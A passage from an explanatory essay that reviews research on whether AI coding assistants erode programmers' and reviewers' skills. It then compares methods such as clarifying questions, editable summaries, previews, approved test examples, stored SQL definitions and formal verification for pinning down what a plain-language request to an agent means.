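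The group with AI scored significantly lower. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, in 23 minutes instead of 25, but chance could easily explain that difference. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

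The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. It was smaller on questions about concepts and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this breakdown in advance, but they offer a plausible explanation. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing them required the concepts that the quiz tested. Debugging is the part of the quiz closest to checking an agent's work.

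People who used AI scored lower at every level of experience, including those who had programmed for seven years or more. "Novice" here therefore means someone new to the library being used, as experienced operators often are.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
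|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

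The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. Retyping the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the score.

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the average effect, but the comparison between usage patterns is only descriptive. A programmer who already understood the ideas behind Trio could more easily have managed by asking only a few conceptual questions.

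The quiz also came minutes after the tasks, so it doesn't show what participants would remember months later. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents require less participation than a chat assistant. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment didn't test it.

### Do other experiments agree?

Bergh and Vassar's experiment on students learning C is close to a replication. Students who used ChatGPT had lower quiz scores. Two days later, 12 of the 29 who had used it could not recall any line of their own code, compared with one of the 26 who had not.

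Results from other subjects are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Practising mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17%, but a version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, those who had used an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, and most of it remained a week later. Fan concludes that existing measurements can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

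Checking also takes persistence, because a reviewer has to keep looking when a change seems fine at first. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured persistence with fraction problems. In their first experiment, some participants solved 12 problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

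| Last three problems | After using AI | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 305 people: solved | 57% | 74% |
| First experiment: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment, 585 people: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second experiment: skipped | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could meet that cutoff by asking the AI. For the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

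In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, similar to the people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but its three easy problems were a poor way to detect differences in ability or motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who had requested AI help were later slower without it, although they too had chosen whether to ask.

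Participants in the fractions experiments were paid the same however many problems they solved, and the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes. The results may therefore reflect a brief loss of motivation when people lost the AI's help, rather than a lasting loss of skill. A developer whose employer depends on the result has much more reason to persist. The experiments are better evidence that asking for answers displaces practice than that AI makes people give up at work.

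### What happens to working developers

Testing whether experts lose their skill means following them for months or years. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Most said they spent less time on most development tasks, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. Their work shifted towards directing, evaluating and correcting AI output. The survey also asked about skills, but the paper doesn't report those answers. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote and deleted much more code. Neither study measured whether developers became better or worse at finding errors.

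In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes taking a simple coding test after more than a decade as a programmer. Malouf could explain the solution, and even teach it, but gave up on writing the code. Malouf seems to have lost the ability to write code from memory, but someone who can still teach the solution might have no trouble spotting a mistake in an agent's version.

Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) surveyed 48 people, mostly software engineers, for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*. Respondents said that with AI they used a debugger less and put less effort into breaking problems into parts. Those with at least five years' experience reported larger changes. These answers are consistent with people practicing the skills less, which could weaken them, but the survey relied on memory and didn't measure skills.

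Most junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI. One felt they would never be as good as somebody who "grew up without artificial intelligence". But in 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer needed to ask senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use, and their remaining questions were about architecture, project conventions and business rules. Those conversations could teach them what the shop means by "inactive", which practising SQL would not.

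People are unreliable judges of their own skills, and can overestimate a decline or miss one. Malouf may have just been rusty, and someone who never takes a coding test may not notice they have gotten worse.

### Experts after AI arrives: the colonoscopy studies

The closest field measurement of experts' skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

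Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

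The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop in detection rates. After the software arrived, the centres chose at random which colonoscopies would use it, according to The Hospitalist. That makes the later procedures without AI comparable to the later ones with it, but not to the earlier ones. The researchers were surprised that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will usually have a lower rate in the next.

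van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

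A later trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
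|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI, but after it was removed, their detection rate was not significantly different from what it had been before they used it. Apparently they neither gained nor lost skill from using it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a small improvement to a drop of about 5 points. The trial is therefore evidence against the Polish finding, but it doesn't rule out a similar effect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, also presents the evidence as reassuring.

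Colonoscopy differs from code review in ways that could make deskilling either more or less likely among programmers. An endoscopist searches a moving picture and may see each part of the bowel only once, while a reviewer can reread a line or run the program. But the endoscopist still performs the whole procedure, with software that only marks the screen, whereas a coding agent takes over most of the work, so programmers lose more practice. The Polish study shows that experts can get measurably worse within months, but not how likely this is among programmers.

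### The case against alarm

Some lost skills don't matter. Few programmers can read the processor instructions a compiler produces, and most never need to. But a compiler, unlike a language model, must meet a definition of correctness. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because remembering syntax will matter less as AI improves. Dana needs to recognise a wrong condition in a script but may never again need to write one from memory.

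People may also need less skill at checking if AI can review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
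|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer doubled at one company, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase in output to AI but can't determine how much of the rest it caused. They regard the company as unusually favourable because it had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools.

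The figures also support the claim that people keep their skill but use it less. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had become worse at reviewing. Human review was hardly thorough before, since about half of all pull requests were already approved without comment.

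### What a revert rate can show

A revert happens only if an accepted change contains a fault, somebody notices it, and they decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Leaving aside changes that people undo for other reasons:

```text
revert rate = faulty share × share noticed × share undone
```

The revert rate can therefore stay constant despite large changes. In this invented example, reviewers let through twice as many faults, but people later notice a smaller share of them.

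| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes with a fault | 4% | 8% |
| Faults that somebody notices | 50% | 25% |
| Noticed faults that people undo | 50% | 50% |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |
| Accepted changes with an unnoticed fault | 2% | 6% |

The study doesn't show that this happened, but its data can't rule it out. People may also revert less often because an agent can now write a repair in minutes. According to estimates by He and colleagues, AI use had multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 by April 2026, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

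The researchers did check whether developers had to repair their own AI-written changes. Within a week of such a change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. This suggests that they were mainly doing more work overall rather than fixing the AI's mistakes, though the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files.

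The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But it measures the combined performance of developers, human reviewers, AI reviewers and tests, so it can't show whether the humans could still find a fault by themselves. Their skill might be unchanged, or it might have declined while AI reviewers caught the faults they missed. He and colleagues also warn that reverts miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

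If AI reviewers reliably catch the mistakes that people no longer catch, a decline in human skill may do little harm. But researchers are only beginning to evaluate these reviewers, according to He and colleagues. AI reviewers also have trouble with the mistakes that come from instructing an agent in conversation. If neither the request nor the project's files define "inactive", the reviewer has to guess, as the agent did. Two systems built on the same model may well make the same guess. In Richter and Papadakis's experiment, all ten programs from one model often agreed on a wrong answer.

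A company that relies on AI review also has to decide which changes can skip human review. To decide well, it needs people who can examine a sample of approved changes and find what the AI reviewer missed. They would need more skill than an ordinary reviewer, because the AI would already have caught the easy mistakes. But the company's daily work would give them little practice at finding the harder ones.

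## Which methods restore precision while people still give instructions in plain language?

Some of those mistakes are easier to prevent than to find in review. If someone defines "inactive" before an agent writes the clean-up script, the agent doesn't have to guess, and a reviewer can check the script against the definition. The operator can do this without writing SQL. A system can ask questions, show its interpretation of a request, propose examples for the operator to approve, store agreed definitions, or translate the request into logic that another program can check.

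### Asking before writing the query

*AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-to-SQL tool that looks for ambiguity before it writes a query. The tool gives a language model the question, the database structure and a list of seven kinds of ambiguity, with examples.

| What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|
| Which table or column | "Oldest user" could mean age or registration date |
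| Which stored value | The question has "New York City", but the database has "NYC" |
| Which operation | "Users by registration date" could mean sort, group or filter |
| Where a fact comes from | For "taller than Michael Jordan", the height could come from the database or from the model |
| Missing context | "Exchange rate", with no currencies or date |
| A false assumption | A question about the participants in an event that never took place |
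| Limits of time or place | "After the 2018 World Cup" could mean after the final or after that year |

AmbiSQL, which turns plain-language requests into SQL, uses a model to mark each unclear phrase and write a multiple-choice question about it. One test request is for the number of drivers who were born after the Vietnam War ended and have been "ranked 2". The choices are 29 March 1973 or 30 April 1975 for the end of the war, and the "position" or "rank" column for "ranked 2". The user can also type a different answer or skip the question. AmbiSQL adds the answers to the request, checks it again for ambiguities, and only then generates the SQL. It also logs the answers, so an auditor could later see who chose which meaning.

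Ding and colleagues present AmbiSQL as a demonstration with 40 prepared questions and give no figures for how often it improves the SQL. *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026), a VLDB workshop paper, tests two ways of detecting ambiguity on 300 database tasks with 1,550 known ambiguities. In one, a model reads the question and lists whatever seems unclear. In the other, the model writes ten different SQL queries for the question and then looks for differences between them. The table gives the share of ambiguities found, as a range across three open-weight models.

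| Kind of ambiguity | Reading the question | Comparing queries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague criterion, such as "top" | 86–95% | 74–89% | 92–97% |
| Which table or column a word refers to | 80–91% | 56–86% | 90–97% |
| Whether to include records with no match in another table | 20–38% | 40–86% | 48–89% |
| How to treat missing values | 17–23% | 28–38% | 38–41% |
| How to round numbers | 5–10% | 4–15% | 9–19% |
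| All kinds | 57–63% | 53–66% | 66–72% |

Reading the question is a good way to find vague words, but comparing queries is better for finding choices that come up only when somebody writes the SQL. For instance, someone might ask for a list of the shop's customers with their orders. The way the query joins the two tables determines whether the list includes customers who have never ordered, though nothing in the wording of the request shows that this choice exists.

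Together the two approaches still missed about a third of the ambiguities. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts each question as settling only one ambiguity even if the answer settles two. But the models also rarely asked about rounding, even though their own ten queries handled it differently in 44% of the tasks with a rounding ambiguity.

Combining the approaches produced about ten questions per request, and few sales managers would answer that many to get one figure. Liu and Erdelt also gave the list to an agent that could ask a simulated user only a few questions. The share of initial tasks it solved rose from 16% to 25% with one model, from 23% to 31% with another and from 28% to 32% with the third. Questions found by reading alone helped about as much, but comparing queries had little chance to improve the score because the benchmark counts choices about joins and missing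 values as less important.

### The cost of needless questions

Fang and colleagues, who found that models ask too few questions by default, also propose CONTRA, a method for choosing better ones. It lists many possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops those that the request already answers or that don't affect what the program should do. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups consistently give different outputs for at least one input. For the clean-up script, CONTRA would keep "One year or two?" but drop a question about whether to use NOT EXISTS or an equivalent form.

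The table compares CONTRA with three alternatives, averaged over four models that could each ask up to five questions.

| Method | Share of necessary questions asked | Share of its questions that were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 19% | 42% |
| A second agent reviews the decision | 24% | 33% |
| ClarifyGPT, which asks when sample programs disagree | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

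ClarifyGPT asks so many needless questions partly because two programs can give different results when the request is clear but one of them has a bug. CONTRA reduces this problem by requiring at least two of the three programs in a group to give the same result. It is the best of the four on both measures, but it still fails to ask more than 60% of the necessary questions, and it has to write six programs to test each candidate.

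Some relevant questions are useless because the user can't answer them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) contrast "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" with a question about the address shown in an error message, which a user can answer. They removed information from descriptions of real software problems, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model to ask only for information that was likely to help and that a user could supply. The agent solved about 37% of the problems with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Asking more questions often made no difference or lowered the success rate.

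An AI system with access to the right answers played the user in all these tests. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which also uses a simulated user, warns that such users lack the variability of real people. A real manager might misread a question, pick the first option to save time, or not know the answer.

How a model receives the answers also matters. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models every important question together with its answer in *ClarifyCodeBench*. The models wrote much better programs than they did from the ambiguous request, but slightly worse ones than they did from a complete request. This supports AmbiSQL's practice of rewriting the request to include the answers.

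Clarifying questions restore exact meaning, and a saved log of the answers adds to the audit trail. The questions work for people who can't read SQL if the system puts its technical choices in plain language. Most managers won't understand "Left join or inner join?", but they can say whether the list should include customers with no orders. Clarifying questions don't protect the operator from choices the system makes without asking.

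### Showing the interpretation

A system can instead show how it has understood the request and let the operator correct it. Brooker compares this to one person saying to another, "Let me say that back to you to check I got it."

*Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (Tang, Smith and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets developers change code by editing a description of it. A developer selects some code, and a language model summarises it in one to three sentences. For the clean-up script, the summary might be "Deletes every customer who has placed no order in the past two years." The developer changes "two" to "three", the tool highlights the edit, and the model rewrites the code to match. The developer sees the old and new code side by side and decides whether to accept the change.

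Fifteen developers used the tool on three small projects with libraries most of them did not know well. They could edit the summary, type a direct instruction such as "change two years to three", or both.

| How they gave the instruction | Share of subtasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction only | 42% | 84% |
| Edited summary only | 32% | 93% |
| Both | 26% | 80% |

These figures don't establish that summaries work better. The developers chose a method for each subtask, and tended to edit summaries for small changes and give direct instructions for large ones. Those who used both may have switched because their first attempt had failed. With so few people, the gap could also be due to chance.

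The developers rated direct instructions as easier to write but summaries as more helpful for understanding the code. Some said that reading and editing a summary forced them to understand the code before changing it. Several thought that leaving most of a summary untouched made the model less likely to alter other parts of the code. So editing a summary may restore some comprehension as well as exact meaning, though it requires more reading.

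GPT-4o writes the summary in this tool, and Tang and colleagues accept that it may not correspond exactly to the code. If the summary of Dana's script left out the condition on registration dates, Dana could approve a description that was correct but incomplete. For restricted languages, ordinary software can turn each part of a query into a fixed English phrase. The resulting text may be clumsy, but it doesn't leave out a condition by accident. Tang and colleagues cite earlier tools that explained SQL step by step in this way, and report that these tools improved users' accuracy and confidence.

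A preview of the effects removes the need to summarise the code. Before deleting anything, the system could search with the same condition and show how many customers match, who registered most recently and who has spent the most. The sales manager would notice yesterday's new customer in that list without reading any SQL. Terraform's plan command previews changes to servers and databases in the same way. Liu and Erdelt suggest that the system could answer ambiguous questions by running several queries and showing the user the results that differ, but they haven't tested this.

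Previews have limits. The command that produces one must not be able to change the data, unlike the Prisma command that wiped a live database while working out a list of differences. A preview also covers only today's data. If Dana's script runs every night, a condition that looks right in December could delete the wrong people in June. The operator also has to check the list carefully, which is harder when it contains 4,000 names.

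### Approving examples

A person who struggles to define an "inactive" customer may still know that one who registered yesterday should not be removed. TiCoder, a system introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), turns such judgements into tests.

A language model writes several programs for the request and several tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user says whether the expected output is right or wrong, or that the input should never occur. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and repeats the process.

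Suppose that a model has written four programs for "remove inactive customers", each with a different rule.

| Rule | Last ordered 18 months ago, logs in weekly | Registered yesterday, no order yet | Last ordered and logged in in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order in the past year | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| No order in the past two years | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| No login in the past year | Keep | Keep | Delete |
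| No order in the past year, registered over a year ago | Delete | Keep | Delete |

TiCoder scores a test by dividing the number of programs in the smaller group by the number in the larger. The customer from 2019 scores 0/4, or zero, because all four programs agree. The other two customers each score 2/2, or one, so TiCoder would ask about one of them. If the manager says that both customers should stay, only the login rule remains.

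That could still be the wrong rule. A manager who wants to delete people who registered over two years ago and have not ordered in the past two years would give the same two answers, but none of the four programs follows that rule. If the system asked about somebody who logs in every week and last ordered in 2019, the manager would say "delete". No program would fit all three answers, so the system would have to write new ones.

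*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. In each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five that an AI system appeared to have suggested. They did one task without TiCoder, one by approving or rejecting two proposed tests, and one by typing the expected outputs themselves.

| | No tests | Approving or rejecting | Typing the output |
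|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement of the programs | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 5 min 28 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Reported mental effort, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from approving or rejecting tests was statistically significant, as were both reductions in effort, but the differences in time were not. The experiment favoured TiCoder because the researchers picked tests that were certain to eliminate at least one faulty program if participants answered correctly. In practice, a model might propose tests that every program passes.

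Approving a proposed answer is easier than typing one, but it is also risky. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 proposed approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. If the model had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too. When a user gives a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test they are unsure about.

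In a separate simulation of TiCoder with a user who always answered correctly, asking up to five questions raised the share of tasks solved by about 46 percentage points on average across four models. That is an upper limit for the method with those models, which date from 2024 or earlier. CONTRA, tested with models from 2026, also runs programs to find inputs that give different outputs. It then asks the user a question in words, whereas TiCoder shows a concrete case.

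Examples can also lead to more general rules. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), by one of TiCoder's creators, describes postconditions, statements that must hold for every output. For the strict reading of "remove duplicates", one postcondition is that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list. Language models can write postconditions from an English description. AI-written postconditions caught about one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs in Java programs.

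Approved examples restore some of the operator's ability to check the result, even if the operator can't read code. They also improve the record, because the team can keep them as tests and rerun them whenever an agent changes the script. A later reader can see what somebody agreed to, but not why. The operator is still responsible for cases that the examples don't cover. Lahiri adds that TiCoder needs many candidate programs to find good questions, which takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.

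### Definitions that outlast the conversation

Some teams keep specifications in files next to the code so that an agent working months later doesn't have to guess the answer to a question the operator has already settled. With tools such as Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, an agent first drafts a list of requirements in English. The operator corrects the draft, the agent writes code from it, and the file remains for the next change.

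Brooker's point about reusing agreed terms also applies to these files, but it rests on experience rather than measurement, and Brooker's employer makes Kiro. Lahiri, who works at GitHub's parent company Microsoft, accepts that Spec Kit makes code easier to trace back to requirements, but objects that the requirements are still informal text, so no program can check that the code follows them.

The independent evidence is indirect. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left the relevant details in the written description of a software problem, the agent succeeded almost twice as often as when they removed them. In the AfterVibe experiment, detailed specifications let a second agent rebuild most of a change. Both results support writing the details down, but neither experiment covered a file that a team had used for a year, while the code may have changed and the file had not. The agents at Idaho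 National Laboratory overlooked written instructions during long sessions, so even a correct file doesn't guarantee correct code.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) addresses an earlier problem, that people without technical training find it hard to write such a document at all. Its system leads them through a series of questions to produce a full set of requirements for a website. The large-scale evaluation also uses simulated users instead of real ones.

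For data, a team can go further and store the definition in a formal language. The shop could create a view, which is a stored query that other queries can use by name:

```sql
CREATE VIEW inactive_customers AS
SELECT id
FROM customers
WHERE registered_at < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '2 years'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM orders
    WHERE orders.customer_id = customers.id
      AND orders.placed_at >= CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '2 years'
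);
```

This view lists customers who registered more than two years ago and have not ordered in the past two years. An agent asked to remove inactive customers can use the view instead of inventing a rule. Products called semantic layers or metric layers do the same for a whole company by storing one formula for each measure, such as revenue or active customers, which every report uses. The sales manager and the accountant then get the same figure even if they phrase their questions differently.

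A stored definition helps only if the system connects it to the request. The benchmark that Liu and Erdelt used supplies written definitions of business terms. Its largest group of ambiguities, 368 of the 1,550, consists of questions that don't make clear which defined concept they refer to. The three open-weight models found 86% to 90% of these by reading the question. The benchmark's ambiguities are deliberate, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in a company. But it could arise in the shop, where the marketing team might call people inactive if they ignore its emails.

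A shared definition also spreads its own mistakes. If the view wrongly includes customers who are waiting for a refund, every report and script that uses it will include them too. Still, a single definition is easier to correct than 30 separate queries, and keeping it in version control restores a record of who changed it and when. Someone has to be responsible for updating the definition when the business changes, and that person needs to read SQL or work with someone who does.

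### Letting a program check the specification

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody has chosen, so some researchers want AI systems to prove that their code is correct. As in Djinnlang, a separate program checks the proof, but here the AI system also translates the English request into the formal specification. Willison (2025) reports computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring this kind of verification into ordinary programming, because language models make the difficult tools easier to use.

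The proof relates two formal texts, the code and the specification. No program can check either one against the operator's intention, because the intention isn't a formal text. Suppose the specification for Dana's script is "the script deletes only customers who have placed no order in the past two years". A script that deletes nobody meets this specification. Changing it to "the script deletes exactly those customers" rules out the empty script, but it also requires the script to delete everyone who registered yesterday and hasn't ordered yet, so the shop would lose its newest customers even though the proof succeeded.

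Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none repeat. Expert reviewers had rated the specification as strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

An automated check found the mistake by using examples of correct outputs. A good specification should accept each correct output and reject most altered versions of it. If the right result is 2 and 3, a specification that also accepts an empty list is too weak. The operator can run this check before anyone writes the program, but it needs correct examples, and only the operator can say which examples are correct.

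### How well do the translations work?

Brooker's main example of combining language models with logic is a service that his colleagues at Amazon built to check chatbots' answers against a company's written policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. A language model translates a policy document into logical rules, which an expert can review. Later, three language models separately translate each of the chatbot's answers into logic. If their translations agree, a program called a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

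One of their examples is a park with complicated prices. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 and wants to enter in the low season, when admission is $37.50. With the 40% discount for seniors, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit costs $35.75, so "No, that is not enough" looks right, and two Claude models accepted that answer. The solver found that the visitor can buy $15 of credit for $9, which reduces the discount to 25% but brings the total down to $35.34.

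This result depends on how the system translated "the final expense", the amount to which the policy applies the tax. The system translated it as the amount the visitor actually spends. If the park instead charges tax on the admission fee before credit, the same purchase costs $35.94 and the visitor can't afford it. The solver's arithmetic is correct under either reading, and only somebody who knows the park's intention can choose between them.

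An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-answer pairs, each judged three times. Nobody had corrected the logical rules beforehand. The table compares the service with a simpler method in which a language model judges the answer without using logical rules.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, three translations must agree | 15% | 5.6% |
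| Logic, one translation | 28% | 7.8% |
| Three judgements by language models must agree | 32% | 7.6% |

An and colleagues emphasise their service's 99.4% "soundness", which they calculate by counting wrong approvals as a share of all decisions. A system that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The service's approvals are only somewhat more reliable than those of the language models, and it approves half as many correct answers. An and colleagues consider that a good trade-off for banks and hospitals, where a wrong approval can do serious harm and a person can handle the cases the service doesn't approve.

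Human review made a larger difference. After people revised the rules for an airline's refund policy, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45%, and wrong approvals fell from two to zero. The test had only 62 items, and the reviewers had run some of them while revising the rules. The review took several hours, and much of the work was settling what the policy meant, such as whether passengers on a long-delayed flight can get a refund if they travelled anyway.

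Reviewers who can't read logic can read a structured English version, which the service produces from fixed templates, and check sample cases. But a long policy still takes a long time to review in plain English. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, and An and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing large numbers of interacting rules is difficult.

Research on code shows a similar division between the proof and the translation. AI systems have become much better at the proofs. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) cites a collection of 12,504 formal specifications, on which general-purpose models succeeded 27% of the time in the proof language Lean. In the more recent Djinnlang experiment, two models completed every proof for three programs. Lahiri reports that a system called VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data. Another, 3DGen, translated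 the prose of internet standards into a formal language for data formats, from which other software generated code for 20 formats.

Translation from English remains the weaker step. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that turns English sentences, such as "every refund request eventually gets a reply", into a logic for the order of events. It scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets of sentences. But before the main tests, the researchers removed 48% of the material in the existing benchmarks because they found it ambiguous or inconsistent, so the high scores apply to sentences that were already clear.

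Code in everyday programming languages needs still more translation to be verified. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) uses agents to convert an ordinary program, its documentation and the property a developer wants to verify into a language that a proof checker accepts. According to the paper, the result should not be treated as a complete proof about the original program, because nothing guarantees that the conversions are faithful. A developer has to review them and report anything the agents misunderstood.

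Formal verification lets people check the code again, often far more thoroughly than a human reviewer could, and moves the remaining uncertainty into the specification. This helps when the specification is much shorter or clearer than the code, but it is least useful when the hard part was deciding what to ask for.

### Who can use each method?

| Method | What the operator reads | What an operator who can't read formal text has to trust |
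|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Questions and options in English | That the system asked about every choice that matters |
| Editable summary | A description of the code | That the description is complete and the new code matches it |
| Preview of effects | The records or servers that would change | That the command will do only what the preview listed |
| Approved examples | Individual cases | That the code treats other cases sensibly |
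| Specification file | Requirements in English | That the code follows the requirements |
| Shared definition | A formula, or an explanation of it | That the formula matches the explanation |
| Checked proof | A formal specification, or a version in structured English | That the formal specification captures the English |

The sales manager can answer clarifying questions, judge examples and look through a preview without learning SQL. Approved examples and previews are the safest of these, because the manager judges particular customers, and ordinary software rather than a language model does the comparison. Summaries and specification files are also in English, but a manager who relies on them alone can't tell whether the code matches them.

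Shared definitions and proofs need at least one person who can read formal text, but that person doesn't have to be present for every request. Dana can write the view of inactive customers once, and the manager can then use the term for years. This is a better use of Dana's knowledge of SQL than reviewing every script, because one careful reading of a short definition protects all the requests that use it.

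The methods also work together. The manager could decide whether people who log in but never buy should stay, and approve five example customers. Dana could write the definition and test it on those examples. Before each deletion, the database could show the manager which customers it will delete. If nobody at the shop reads SQL, an agent would have to write the definition, but the manager could still do everything else. Until the first preview appears, the five examples would then be the only check on how the definition classifies the other customers.
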